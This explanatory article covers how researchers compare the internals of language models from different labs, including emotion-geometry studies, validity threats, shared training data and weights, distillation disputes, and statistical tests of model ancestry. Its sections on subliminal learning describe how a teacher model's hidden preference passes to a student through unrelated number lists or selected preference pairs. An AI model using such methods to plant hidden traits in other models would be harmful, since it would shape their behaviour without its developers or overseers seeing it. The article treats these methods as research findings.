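# Correlation and causation in comparisons of model internals across AI labs

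## What a comparison across labs measures and what it can claim

A large language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text. Dozens of companies and research groups, or labs, build such models, and many publish the finished networks, so anyone with suitable hardware can compare the insides of two of them. People who do this often find similarities between models from different labs. These similarities are hard to explain because the models already have so much in common, including web text, code, training methods and sometimes one another's outputs. A similarity found across ten models may therefore have ten separate causes or a single shared one.

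### Inside a language model

A model's *weights* are the billions of numbers set during training, and they stay fixed once training ends. Its *activations* are the numbers it computes from those weights each time it processes a text. The model first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers. A stack of *layers*, 24 to 32 in the small models discussed below, then updates those lists one layer at a time.

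Between the layers runs the *residual stream*. At each token position this is one running list of numbers: every layer reads the list, computes an update and adds it on. The state after layer ℓ is therefore

h(ℓ) = h(0) + all updates from layers 1 to ℓ,

where h(0) is the starting list for the token. *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) describes the stream as the only channel through which a model's components communicate across layers and positions, which makes it the natural place to take measurements.

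An *internal statistic* is any number computed from weights or activations. Many internal statistics concern directions. For example, the average residual stream over passages about fear, minus the average over passages about many different emotions, is a vector that points towards fear. The angle between that vector and the one for sadness is an internal statistic.

Developers train a model in two stages. In *pretraining*, the network learns to predict the next token in an enormous body of text, which produces a *base* model. In *post-training*, the developer trains it further on examples of good answers and on ratings of answers, which produces an *instruct* model, the kind people chat with. Everything the developer sets, from the data and architecture to the random seed, makes up the *training recipe*. Models that share central parts of a recipe form a *family*. The recipe doesn't list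 the features that the model will end up with. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn." Nobody at any lab specified how a model should represent fear relative to sadness, so if models from several labs represent the two in a similar relation, the similarity needs an explanation.

### Comparing models of different width

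The residual stream of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 1.5B holds 1,536 numbers per token, while that of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B holds 4,096, so the two cannot be compared number by number. Equal widths would not help much, because the seventh number in one model has no particular relation to the seventh number in another.

Neuroscientists faced this problem earlier, when comparing brains. *Representational geometry* (Kriegeskorte and Kievit, 2013) describes a way around it called representational similarity analysis. Researchers record the pattern of activity for each stimulus in a set, measure the distance between the patterns for every pair of stimuli, and put those distances in a square table. They then do the same for the other brain or network and correlate the two tables. Each table has one row and one column per stimulus, regardless of the number of neurons, so nobody has to decide which neuron corresponds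 to which.

A widely used score in this spirit is linear *centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, proposed for comparing neural networks. Let X hold one model's activations, with a row per input and a column per unit, and let Y hold the other model's activations for the same inputs. Subtract from every column its own mean. Then

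CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖M‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries of M. The score runs from 0 to 1. Suppose three toy models read three words:

| Input | Model A, unit 1 | Model A, unit 2 | Model B, only unit | Model C, only unit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| joy | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| delight | 1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| grief | −2 | 0 | −2 | 0 |

To compare A with B, we multiply B's column entry by entry with each of A's columns and add the products. That gives 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 and 1 − 1 + 0 = 0, so the numerator is 6² + 0² = 36. XᵀX has 6 and 2 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so its size is √40, about 6.32. YᵀY is 6. The CKA is 36 / (6.32 × 6), or 0.95. The same calculation gives 4 / (6.32 × 2), or 0.32, for A against C, and 0 for B against C. A and B score 0.95 because both put grief far from the other two words, even though B has one unit where A has two and does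 not distinguish joy from delight. Two models can therefore score high when one lacks a distinction that the other makes.

Swapping A's two units and multiplying all its numbers by ten leaves its CKA with the original A at 1. CKA deliberately ignores rotation and overall scale because they are arbitrary. Kornblith and colleagues argue against ignoring more than that. They prove that a score which ignores every invertible linear transformation, including uneven stretching, gives the same value for any two representations with at least as many independent units as there are inputs. Such a score would be useless for comparing models with thousands of units on only 21 inputs.

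CKA is closely related to the brain scientists' method because both essentially compare two tables of similarities between inputs, as *Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (2021) explains. The variants differ in how they measure similarity within each table and how they then compare the tables. The measure used within the tables determines which transformations the final score ignores, according to the survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023).

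### Twenty-one emotions in twelve models

In April 2026, researchers at Anthropic reported that 171 emotion concepts correspond to directions in the residual stream of the company's model Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that these directions form an orderly pattern. Jeong asked whether such a pattern is specific to one model or common to language models generally in *Shared Emotion Geometry Across Small Language Models* (2026), which compared base and instruct versions from six model families.

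| Family | Developer | Parameters (billions) | Width | Anisotropy, base / instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3 | Google | 1 | 1,152 | 0.997 / 0.982 |
| Qwen 2.5 | Alibaba | 1.5 | 1,536 | 0.830 / 0.848 |
| SmolLM2 | Hugging Face | 1.7 | 2,048 | 0.854 / 0.808 |
| Llama 3.2 | Meta | 3 | 3,072 | 0.649 / 0.627 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | Mistral AI | 7 | 4,096 | 0.532 / 0.491 |
| Llama 3.1 | Meta | 8 | 4,096 | 0.642 / 0.680 |

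Jeong gave every model the same short third-person passages, several for each of 21 labels such as afraid, blissful, guilty and neutral. At each layer, Jeong recorded the residual stream at the last token of each passage, averaged it over the passages for each label, and subtracted the average over all 21 labels, which gave 21 directions per layer. For each model, Jeong kept the layer where the directions were furthest apart on average (between 25% and 58% of the way through the network) and tabulated the cosine similarity of every pair. Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same and 0 when they are at right angles.

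Twenty-one emotions make 210 pairs. To compare two models, Jeong computed the Spearman correlation between their values for these pairs, which measures only how similarly the models rank the pairs from most to least alike. Among the instruct models of five families, the ten correlations range from 0.74 (Qwen 2.5 with Llama 3.1) to 0.92 (the two Llamas), with a mean of 0.83. Base and instruct versions of the same model correlate more strongly, at 0.92 to 0.985.

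Gemma-3 is the exception. Its instruct version correlates with the other five at 0.53 to 0.63, and its base version correlates with every other model at about 0.2. Jeong attributes this to high *anisotropy*, measured as the average cosine similarity between a model's activations for twenty unrelated neutral sentences. A value of 0.997 means that the activations all point in nearly the same direction, so the remaining angles between emotions may be mostly noise. Jeong therefore calls Gemma-3 immature and excludes it from the claim that the geometry is shared.

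Jeong presents the shared arrangement as "a phenomenon to be explained" and lists three possible explanations that can't be distinguished using the data. Learning to predict the next token in any text with human feeling in it may lead to this arrangement. The training corpora may overlap so heavily that every model inherited it from the same documents. Or it may be a property of human language, particularly of how people talk about emotion in English, so that any competent model of English will have it. These explanations predict different results for models outside the sample. If overlapping documents are responsible, models trained on no documents in common should agree less. If English is responsible, a model trained only on, say, Japanese should differ even with the same objective.

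A model can also get its geometry from another model instead of from text, through copied weights or training on the other model's outputs. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B partly from Llama 3.1 8B, and those two have the highest correlation of the ten. The agreement could also come partly from the measurement, since all twelve models processed the same passages.

### The effect of a change to the recipe

Each of these candidates says that something about training made the models alike. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, give such claims an exact form. Let ψ (psi) be a training recipe, *a* a change to it, and *y* an outcome that one can measure on the finished model. Write y(a) for the outcome with the change and y(∅) for the outcome without it. The *recipe effect* is

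τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ].

E stands for the average over repeated training runs, which vary a little even when the recipe does not.

Jeong's question is about a correlation between two models, but the outcome must describe a single model. We can therefore take Mistral 7B's table of distances as a fixed reference and let *y* be a model's correlation with it. Let ψ be the recipe of Llama 3.1 8B, and let *a* be the change that replaces every document Mistral AI also used with an equal amount of fresh text. Suppose, with invented numbers, that runs of the original recipe average 0.80 and runs of the altered one average 0.60. The recipe effect is then −0.20, so shared documents account for 0.20 of the agreement and something else accounts for the remaining 0.60.

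Nobody has run that experiment on Llama 3.1, and hardly anyone could run it at the scale of the largest models. Researchers instead study the models that already exist. König and colleagues call this the observational approach. They judge it and every other substitute for the full experiment by four kinds of validity taken from the social sciences.

*Statistical validity* concerns whether an estimate from a finite sample is reliable. Jeong's 210 values per model are not independent observations, because each emotion figures in 20 of them. Jeong therefore declines to give a p-value for the correlation between Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.2, though the figure's heading still prints one (7.7 × 10⁻⁵¹). The usual remedy, which Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe, is to shuffle the stimulus labels many times and see how high the correlation gets by chance. A shuffle test would show that two given models agree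 about these emotions beyond chance, but not how far the result extends to other models. For that question, the sample is five model families, and fewer independent cases if some are related. Jeong also calls the correlations unusually high even for repeated runs of one model with different random seeds, but the sample includes no such runs for comparison.

A reliable estimate has *internal validity* if it reflects a causal effect. The usual threat is a *confounder*, a factor that influences both the supposed cause and the outcome and so makes them correlate even if neither causes the other. König and colleagues give calendar time as an example. Newer models have newer architectures and need less computing power to reach a given test score, but over the same years developers also tuned their training data towards the tests.

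Across the twelve models in Jeong's sample, anisotropy falls as the number of parameters rises (a Spearman correlation of −0.82), and Jeong concludes that scale matures the geometry. But the smallest models come from Google and the largest from Mistral AI and Meta, so size varies along with data, tokenizer and everything else that differs between developers. Only the two Llamas allow a comparison within one developer's line of models. The larger base model has almost the same anisotropy as the smaller (0.642 against 0.649), and the larger instruct model has more (0.680 against 0.627). One pair of related models proves little either way, but if size caused the decline, one would expect the larger Llama to have clearly lower anisotropy.

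Explaining why the geometry is shared faces a more basic problem than confounding. A causal estimate also requires positivity, which means that every value of the supposed cause must occur somewhere in the data. All twelve models learned by predicting the next token in human writing that included a great deal of English. Because these conditions don't vary across the sample, they can't correlate with anything in it, and no adjustment within the sample can reveal their effect. The overlap between training corpora presumably varies from pair to pair, but outsiders can't measure it because, as König and colleagues note, developers of open-weight models commonly don't disclose their data mix.

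Differences between models are no easier to attribute to a cause than similarities. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, repeated the main measurements from Anthropic's study of Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the base version of Google's Gemma 2 27B, using the same 171 emotions and 205,200 newly written stories. Much of the pattern replicated. The axis that explains most of the variation again separates pleasant from unpleasant emotions, and its correlation with human ratings of pleasantness is 0.72, against 0.81 in Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.5 is an instruct model and this Gemma is a base model, but Hollowell does not attribute the gap to post-training, because the models also differ in family and developer, and because the two studies used different stories, as Anthropic did not release its own. A cleaner experiment, which Hollowell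 specifies but did not run, would put the instruct version of the same Gemma through the same procedure.

*External validity* is the extent to which a finding carries over to the recipe one cares about. Jeong's models have at most 8 billion parameters, and the claim covers only those that Jeong counts as mature. Adding back the instruct version of Gemma-3 lowers the lowest correlation from 0.74 to 0.53. Hollowell's result is encouraging because it suggests that an orderly emotion geometry also exists at 27 billion parameters, in a different family. Showing that a causal effect carries over is a further step. König and colleagues warn that an average effect over many families can differ from the effect in any one of them, because the same change to the data may matter a lot in one recipe and hardly at all in another.

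*Construct validity* is the extent to which a measurement captures what the question was about. Jeong's own checks are most worrying here. Jeong recorded activations while models read passages and, separately, while they wrote emotional stories. The tables of distances from the two methods correlated at only 0.09 for Mistral 7B and 0.36 for Llama 3.1 8B. Two ways of measuring "emotion geometry" in one model thus agree far less than two labs' models do when measured the same way. Changing several practical settings at once within the story-writing method lowered the agreement to 0.02 and 0.03, but those two figures deserve less weight because the paper lists one of the two conditions with 8-bit numerical precision in the text and 16-bit in a caption.

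Other evidence also suggests that the material matters. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026), which studied models that process images as well as text, found that switching to a different source of stimuli changed the geometry of six emotions more than switching to a different architecture did. Hollowell found that much of the geometry is present before the first layer. The table of distances from Gemma's token embeddings, the starting lists h(0), correlates at 0.88 with the table from the layer two-thirds of the way up. A good part of the "emotion geometry" may therefore be fairly shallow word meaning. The layers do seem to contribute to arousal, the axis from calm to agitated, because its correlation with human ratings rises from 0.18 in the embeddings to 0.67 at the later layer.

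### Where a feature comes from and what it does

So far the question has been which part of training produced an internal statistic. Papers on model internals often then claim that the statistic produces some behaviour. Testing that claim takes a different experiment. To find out why a feature is there, researchers have to change how they train the model and train it again. They can test what the feature does in a finished model by adding or removing it while the model runs and watching the output.

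*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) sorts claims about model internals by the computer scientist Judea Pearl's ladder: association (what goes with what), intervention (what happens if one changes something) and counterfactual (what would have happened in this very case had something been different). A correlation between two models' distance tables is on the bottom rung. Both causal claims are at least one rung higher. The ladder alone does not distinguish them, since both require an intervention, but they differ in what one intervenes on.

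In Jeong's comparison, Qwen 2.5 1.5B and Llama 3.2 3B behave very differently under pressure. In ten scenarios a simulated user disputed a correct answer for five turns, and Qwen gave way in 80% of them and Llama in 20%. Llama also followed format instructions better (0.85 against 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1). Their emotion geometries nevertheless correlate at 0.81, about average for the sample. Jeong infers that the difference in behaviour arises downstream of the emotion representation, but grants that one pair of models cannot establish this for behaviour in general.

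The correlation is not enough to support the inference. The distance table records how 21 average directions lie relative to one another. It doesn't measure how strongly "anxious" activates when a user insists that the model is wrong, or what later layers do with that signal. Two models could have identical tables even if the "anxious" direction drives capitulation in one and has no influence on it in the other. To test for this influence in Qwen, researchers would have to suppress the direction during the argument and count how often the model still capitulates.

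Jeong did intervene on activations for another purpose. Adding an emotion direction to the instruct version of Gemma-3 at low strength produced coherent text in the matching mood, which is evidence that the direction has some influence on what that model writes. Hollowell ran no such test and describes all the evidence from Gemma 2 as observational. The most direct cross-model result is in *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?*, where emotion directions from one model, after a learned translation into another model's coordinates, still changed the second model's output. The directions therefore have similar effects in both models, but the transfer doesn't show whether this is because the models learned from the same data, because one inherited from the other, or because any model of human emotion would develop similar directions.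 Retraining a model with a changed recipe could show what produces the emotion geometry, but not whether the geometry affects behaviour. If the change removed the geometry and the model's behaviour changed too, the geometry might not be the cause, because changing the recipe also alters many other things in the model.

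## How models from different labs come to share ancestry

Researchers who compare models across labs often describe them as independently trained. Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) describe 44 models this way in *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, including 19 language models from the Llama, Gemma, Mistral, OLMo and Bloomz families. They rotate one model's activations to line up with another's, then compare the step from one concept to another, such as from "cat" to "dog". Between language models, that step points in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.91. Networks with random weights score near zero on this kind of comparison, so the agreement must come from training.

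"Independently trained" means only that each lab ran its own training. The labs may still have used the same text, code, designs, training settings, weights, or outputs of finished models.

### Text

Most developers draw on Common Crawl, an archive of web pages that a small American non-profit has collected since 2008. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) puts it at over 300 billion pages, growing by 3 to 5 billion a month. *A Critical Analysis of the Largest Source for Generative AI Training Data* (Baack, 2024) reports that more than 80% of the tokens in OpenAI's GPT-3 came from it. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI also run their own crawlers, but these visit the same public web. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) notes that most developers' web data therefore overlap at least partly with Common Crawl.

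The raw archive is full of menus, error messages and spam, so developers filter it, and the filters spread between labs too. Baack finds that developers keep reusing a handful of filtered versions, especially Google's C4 and Pile-CC from the research group EleutherAI. EleutherAI made Pile-CC with a classifier that favours pages resembling those Reddit users had upvoted, so every model trained on Pile-CC has that preference built into its data. *DataComp-LM* (2024) compared four public corpora, found that RefinedWeb gave the best models, and adopted its filtering rules for a new corpus. Two corpora can therefore favour the same kinds of page even if they share no pages.

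Developers sometimes choose to train on the same data. BigScience, a research collaboration that built an open multilingual model in 2021 and 2022, included Common Crawl because leaving it out would "risk invalidating comparisons" with earlier models. That choice also made its model less independent of them. The Bloomz models in Shang and colleagues' sample descend from that project.

Anyone can measure how much public corpora overlap. Half of the unique documents in RedPajama come from C4, according to *What's In My Big Data?* (2023). In *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (2025), Alrashed and Orabona looked for near-duplicates in seven Arabic corpora and found that over 40% of the tokens were duplicated between sources. Removing duplicates across all seven left 94% of the documents in ArabicWeb24 but only 53% of those in HPLT 2.0.

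The measured overlap between two corpora also depends on how documents are matched. *What's In My Big Data?* matched whole documents exactly and found that C4 documents make up only 0.04% of mC4-en, although both corpora come from Common Crawl. The figure is probably this low because the two corpora format the same text differently, and exact matching counts differently formatted copies as different documents.

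Shared text could plausibly shape any internal statistic that reflects meaning, such as the distances between emotions in Jeong's comparison, but for most models the amount of shared text is unknown. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, checked the official documentation of 41 releases, 27 of which offered open weights but limited access to data and code. Among those 27 releases, 23 disclosed the size of their corpus, one met the standard for naming its public datasets, and none met the standard for breaking the corpus down by domain. Meta named the sources and proportions for the first Llama but did not give an equivalent breakdown for later Llama models.

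### Code, designs and settings

The Llama, Qwen 2.5, Mistral and SmolLM2 models in Jeong's sample share one basic design, with the same method of encoding word order and the same type of normalisation. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B also have the same number of layers (32) and the same width. Labs also reuse newer designs from their rivals. For example, Moonshot based Kimi K2 on the architecture that DeepSeek published for DeepSeek-V3.

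A shared design is most likely to affect statistics that reflect the mechanics of the network, such as how fast activations grow from layer to layer or which tokens have the largest activations. Two models could have similar values for these statistics even if they were trained on entirely different text.

Shared software can spread mistakes in the same way. In October 2024 Hugging Face acknowledged an error in its training library, which many developers use. When the library split a batch into parts, it averaged the loss in a way that gave too much weight to tokens in parts with less text. Pretraining usually packs text into pieces of equal length, so the error mattered mainly for fine-tuning. Nobody knows how many released models it affected.

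Models meant to be independent can also share starting weights by mistake. PolyPythia is a set of small research models that repeat the same training with different random seeds. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that the versions meant to start from different random weights started from the same ones. Anyone who used these versions to see how much starting weights matter was comparing networks with the same start. Tang and colleagues had to train two replacements.

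Training settings spread between labs through published papers. Meta trained the first Llama with the same optimiser momentum values (0.9 and 0.95) and weight decay (0.1) that OpenAI had reported for GPT-3. The optimiser is the rule that turns errors into weight changes, and weight decay shrinks the weights slightly at every step, so both could influence the size of weights and activations. Numerical precision could too. Later sections cover experiments that vary such settings one at a time.

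The tokenizer has a more direct effect, because it determines how a model splits text into pieces. Models with the same tokenizer receive the same sequence of pieces for a given text and learn starting vectors for the same set of pieces. Developers of open models publish the tokenizer along with the weights, so outsiders can check it. But none of the 27 open-weight releases that Islam and Zaman examined met the standard for access to training code.

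### Weights

A developer who starts from another lab's finished network inherits all of its internal structure. Further training changes some of that structure, but often not much. Post-training barely altered the emotion geometry of the five families that Jeong counts as mature, but it changed Gemma-3's considerably. Similarities seem to survive even pruning, which removes parts of a network. Meta made Llama 3.2 3B partly by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, and Jeong found that the two models separate emotions best at almost the same relative depth, 39.3% of the way through the 3B model and 37.5% through the 8B.

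Small developers reuse weights openly and often. *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026) collected 455 widely used small models from the Hugging Face website whose developers declare which model each was built from, in chains of up to three generations. The sample excludes models without such a declaration, so it can't show how often developers reuse weights without saying so. The next section covers ways to test for undeclared reuse.

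Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models. Two products from different American companies could therefore be built on the same Chinese base model.

### Outputs

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. Labs routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. They can also train on a rival's answers, on public datasets of machine-written text, or on a model's rankings of answers. Some of this training happens by accident, because people post chatbot text on the web and crawlers collect it.

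In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling Claude to improve their own models, in breach of its terms. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges with Claude to DeepSeek, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 13 million to MiniMax. Reuters' *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities* (2026) reported that Anthropic, in a letter dated 10 June, attributed a further 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June to operators affiliated with Alibaba and its Qwen lab.

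The three earlier campaigns mostly targeted reasoning, coding and tool use. Some requests attributed to DeepSeek had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which would make Claude's judgments part of the training signal. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of its release, so one MiniMax model may have learned from two generations of Claude.

According to Anthropic, copying a model has two main consequences. The copies are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and outsiders mistake borrowed progress for independent progress. Researchers can make the same mistake when they compare model internals.

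Chinese officials and experts reject the accusations. Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*, quote Tian Feng, a former research head at the Chinese AI company SenseTime, who says that distillation is common across the industry and that Chinese firms advanced through lawful data and better algorithms. They also quote a Foreign Ministry spokesperson who in April called a similar White House accusation "groundless". Alibaba had not responded to them by publication.

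The counts come from Anthropic, and an exchange with Claude may not have been used for training, so the counts don't show how much of any released model comes from Claude. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a think-tank report that is highly critical of the Chinese labs, acknowledges that benchmark data alone cannot separate distillation from a lab's own progress. Distillation also doesn't affect every lab equally. ByteDance reportedly barred its researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned distilling rival AI models in 2023*).

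Dates matter as well. Alibaba released Qwen 2.5 in 2024, so the campaign of 2026 can't explain why its emotion geometry resembles Llama's.

In ordinary distillation, the student learns to produce text similar to the teacher's, but it doesn't have to compute that text in the same way. Its internals should probably resemble the teacher's only as far as similar behaviour requires. However, the student can acquire much more from the teacher when both start as the same network.

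### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In 2025 Cloud and colleagues reported an effect they called *subliminal learning*. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) describe the design in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*. Researchers instruct a teacher model that it loves owls, then ask it to continue a short list of numbers, such as 192, 437 and 362. They discard replies that contain anything except numbers. They then train a student, which starts as a copy of the same base model, on the remaining lists without the owl instructions. When asked afterwards for its favourite animal, the student often names the owl. In Feng and colleagues' own runs, a student of a cat-loving teacher named the cat up to 87% of the time.

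Cloud and colleagues explain this by the shared starting point. Suppose the teacher differs from the common base by a small change *d* in its weights. Let the matrix *J* describe how the outputs on some set of inputs respond to small changes in the weights. The teacher's outputs then differ from the student's by about *Jd*. One small training step towards those outputs changes the student's weights by

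s = η Jᵀ J d,

where η is the step size. To see whether *s* points the same way as *d*, multiply the two:

d · s = η ‖Jd‖² ≥ 0.

The result can't be negative, so the step never moves the student away from the teacher's change. This holds for any inputs, including number lists that have nothing to do with owls. If the student starts from different weights than the teacher, a different matrix relates changes in its weights to changes in its outputs, and the guarantee no longer holds.

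A toy experiment shows the same thing without any language. A small network has ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs with no task. One copy of the network, the teacher, learns to recognise digits. Another copy, the student, starts with the weights the teacher had before training and learns only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. The student becomes able to classify digits without training on any images of them.

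The owl-loving teacher is a slightly different case, because its preference comes from an instruction, which changes no weights. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) proposes that the instruction acts like a vector added to the teacher's activations, and that the student learns to reproduce this vector. If so, distillation can copy a direction from one model's residual stream into another's, and Jeong measured directions of this kind.

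Tang and colleagues used small Pythia and OLMo models to test how much a teacher and student must share for the student to pick up the teacher's preference. They counted how often a student came to favour the teacher's animal more than every control student did. The control students had trained on numbers from an unbiased model.

| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median gain in those runs (percentage points) |
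|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia and OLMo (different architectures) | 14% | 2.5 |

Transfer therefore does not require shared starting weights, but in Pythia they made a large difference. In OLMo, sharing the training corpus helped slightly more than sharing the starting weights. The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often appeared only after long training that also damaged the student model's language ability.

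Little transfers between larger models from different labs. Feng and colleagues trained a Qwen student and a Llama student on the same million number lists, generated by a Qwen model with a preference for cats. The Qwen student named the cat in 57% to 80% of answers, compared with a few percent for the Llama student. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* reports no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports the same pattern for a skill. A Qwen student trained on a teacher's answers to unrelated questions became 32.5 percentage points better at counting letters, while a student built on Nvidia's Nemotron did not improve.

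Traits pass between model families more easily through ordinary sentences than through numbers, perhaps because the sentences keep faint traces of the subject. Feng and colleagues found words such as "grace" and "reverence" in about one in 200 rows of a dataset meant to convey a liking for Catholicism without mentioning it. After stricter filtering, student models picked up the preference about half as often.

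Preference data, which pair a better answer with a worse one, can also carry a trait to unrelated models. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) describes a method that selects existing pairs without writing new text, keeping those where a hidden instruction would most increase the teacher's preference for the better answer. Four models unrelated to the teacher acquired the resulting trait. A popular preference dataset could pass a trait to models at every lab that uses it, though nobody has shown that this has happened.

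Some researchers doubt that subliminal learning matters outside the laboratory. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) found that the effect vanished when training changed all of a model's weights instead of a small add-on called a LoRA adapter. The effect also depended heavily on context. One student model named the wolf in 98% of replies when its instructions matched those used in training, and in about 1% when they referred to a different assistant.

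Feng and colleagues dispute the first point. When they trained all of a student model's weights on a million examples, it named the owl 86% of the time. Labs train on datasets of that size, so the effect could occur in practice, most plausibly where student and teacher come from the same open base model.

### Why the family tree is a network

One can draw all these channels as a graph. Every corpus, library, published recipe and model release is a point, and an arrow runs from each point to whatever it helped to make. For two labs, A and B, the arrows look like this:

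- **Text:** from Common Crawl to A's model and to B's model.
- **Code and designs:** from a training library, or a published architecture, to both.
- **Settings:** from the GPT-3 paper to both.
- **Weights:** from A's open release to B's model.
- **Outputs:** from A's model to a set of answers, and from there to B's model. A further arrow runs from those answers to the public web, and so to every later model that learns from it.

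Shared text, code and settings are common causes, which make two models alike without either influencing the other. When a lab reuses another lab's weights or trains on its model's outputs, one model does influence the other. Two labs can borrow from each other without making the causal graph circular, as long as each release has its own node, because a model can inherit only from earlier ones.

In a tree, every model would have a single parent. Vicuna, a chatbot from 2023, had two. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) lists its ingredients as Meta's LLaMA weights and about 70,000 conversations from ShareGPT, a site where people posted their chats with OpenAI's ChatGPT. Both parents had learned from Common Crawl, which therefore reached Vicuna by two routes:

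Common Crawl → LLaMA → Vicuna

Common Crawl → ChatGPT → ShareGPT conversations → Vicuna

Researchers nevertheless often draw trees. *LLM DNA* (2025) measured how differently models behave and applied neighbour-joining, a method from biology that turns a table of distances into a family tree. The result looks sensible, with Llama 2 leading to Llama 3, for example. But neighbour-joining returns a tree whatever the true history was. It would have to put Vicuna in one place, losing the link to its other parent. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) points out that an earlier method of this kind produces a tree with no root, which can't show which model came first.

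The extra routes also complicate the experiment imagined earlier, in which Meta retrains Llama 3.1 8B after replacing every document that Mistral AI also used. If the replacement text included web pages written by chatbots that had learned from the removed documents, some of those documents' influence would still reach the new model. The measured recipe effect would then understate how much of the agreement the shared documents caused.

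## Testing whether two models are related

Developers don't always say which models they built on, but outsiders can look for evidence. They can compare the weights if both models are open, but if one is closed, they have only the text it writes.

### A test for shared starting weights

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for open models that gives an exact p-value, the probability of a result at least as extreme if the null hypothesis is true. The null hypothesis is that the two models began training from independently drawn random weights. The test treats everything else about training, including the data, as fixed. Two models can therefore count as independent even if they learned from identical text or one learned from the other's outputs.

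The test relies on a symmetry. Each layer of a language model contains several thousand *hidden units*. Each unit reads the residual stream through its own incoming weights and adds its result back through its own outgoing weights. The order of the units makes no difference, so if someone swaps unit 1 with unit 3, along with their weights, the model computes exactly what it did before.

Training doesn't depend on the order of the units either. Developers draw every unit's starting weights from the same distribution, and standard optimisers update each unit by the same rule regardless of its position. If the starting units were shuffled, training would produce the same finished model with its units shuffled in the same way. So model A's training was just as likely to produce any shuffled copy of A as A itself, and anyone can make thousands of these copies without further training.

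Suppose model A has one layer with four units, which can be arranged in 24 orders, giving 24 versions of A. If model B started independently, its weights carry no information about which order A ended up with, so the real A has exactly a 1 in 24 chance of being the version most similar to B. If B is a fine-tuned copy of A, unit 3 in B will still resemble unit 3 in A, and the real A will be far more similar to B than the shuffled versions are. With four units, the smallest possible p-value is 1/24, or about 0.04. Real layers have thousands of units, which allow much smaller p-values.

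The p-value is valid whatever data the two models were trained on. Shared data may make B resemble A, but it makes B just as likely to resemble a shuffled copy of A.

Comparing B with 99 shuffled copies can't give a p-value below 0.01, so Zhu and colleagues also use a shortcut. They pair each unit in A with a unit in B so that the paired units are as similar as possible overall. They then compute the Spearman correlation between the units' positions in the two models. If the models are independent, the pairing is effectively a random order. The distribution of this correlation for random orders is known, so the correlation converts directly into a p-value. They do this for each layer and combine the results.

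They tried the tests on 21 open models with the Llama 7B architecture, some trained from scratch and others fine-tuned from those. Public documentation shows which of the 210 possible pairs are related: 69 share ancestry and 141 do not. The tests gave tiny p-values for all 69 related pairs. Here are four of the comparisons with Llama 2 7B:

| Model | Relation to Llama 2 7B | Difference in predictions (log scale) | p-value from weights |
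|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B (the first Llama) | trained separately | −11.10 | 0.60 |
| Amber | trained separately | −10.69 | 0.36 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | fine-tuned from it | −10.87 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |
| Code Llama | fine-tuned from it | −10.62 | below 10⁻³⁰⁷ |

The third column measures how much the models' next-token predictions differ. Code Llama's predictions differ more from those of its parent, Llama 2, than Amber's do, although Amber inherited nothing from Llama 2. Comparing the weights easily distinguishes the two cases. It even shows the ancestry of Llemma, a mathematics model trained on a further 750 billion tokens, more than a third as many as Llama 2 was trained on.

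The guarantee only covers false accusations. A developer who copied a model could shuffle its hidden units without changing its behaviour, and the test would probably miss the copying. Zhu and colleagues therefore designed a second version that compares activations. In most current models, each hidden unit computes two numbers from its input, a "gate" value and an "up" value, and multiplies them after transforming the first. Anyone who shuffles the units has to move their gate and up weights together, or the model breaks. The second version matches the units of the two models once by their gate activations and once by their up activations, then checks whether the two matchings agree. Both matchings recover the same shuffle if B is a shuffled copy of A, but they should agree only by chance if the models are unrelated.

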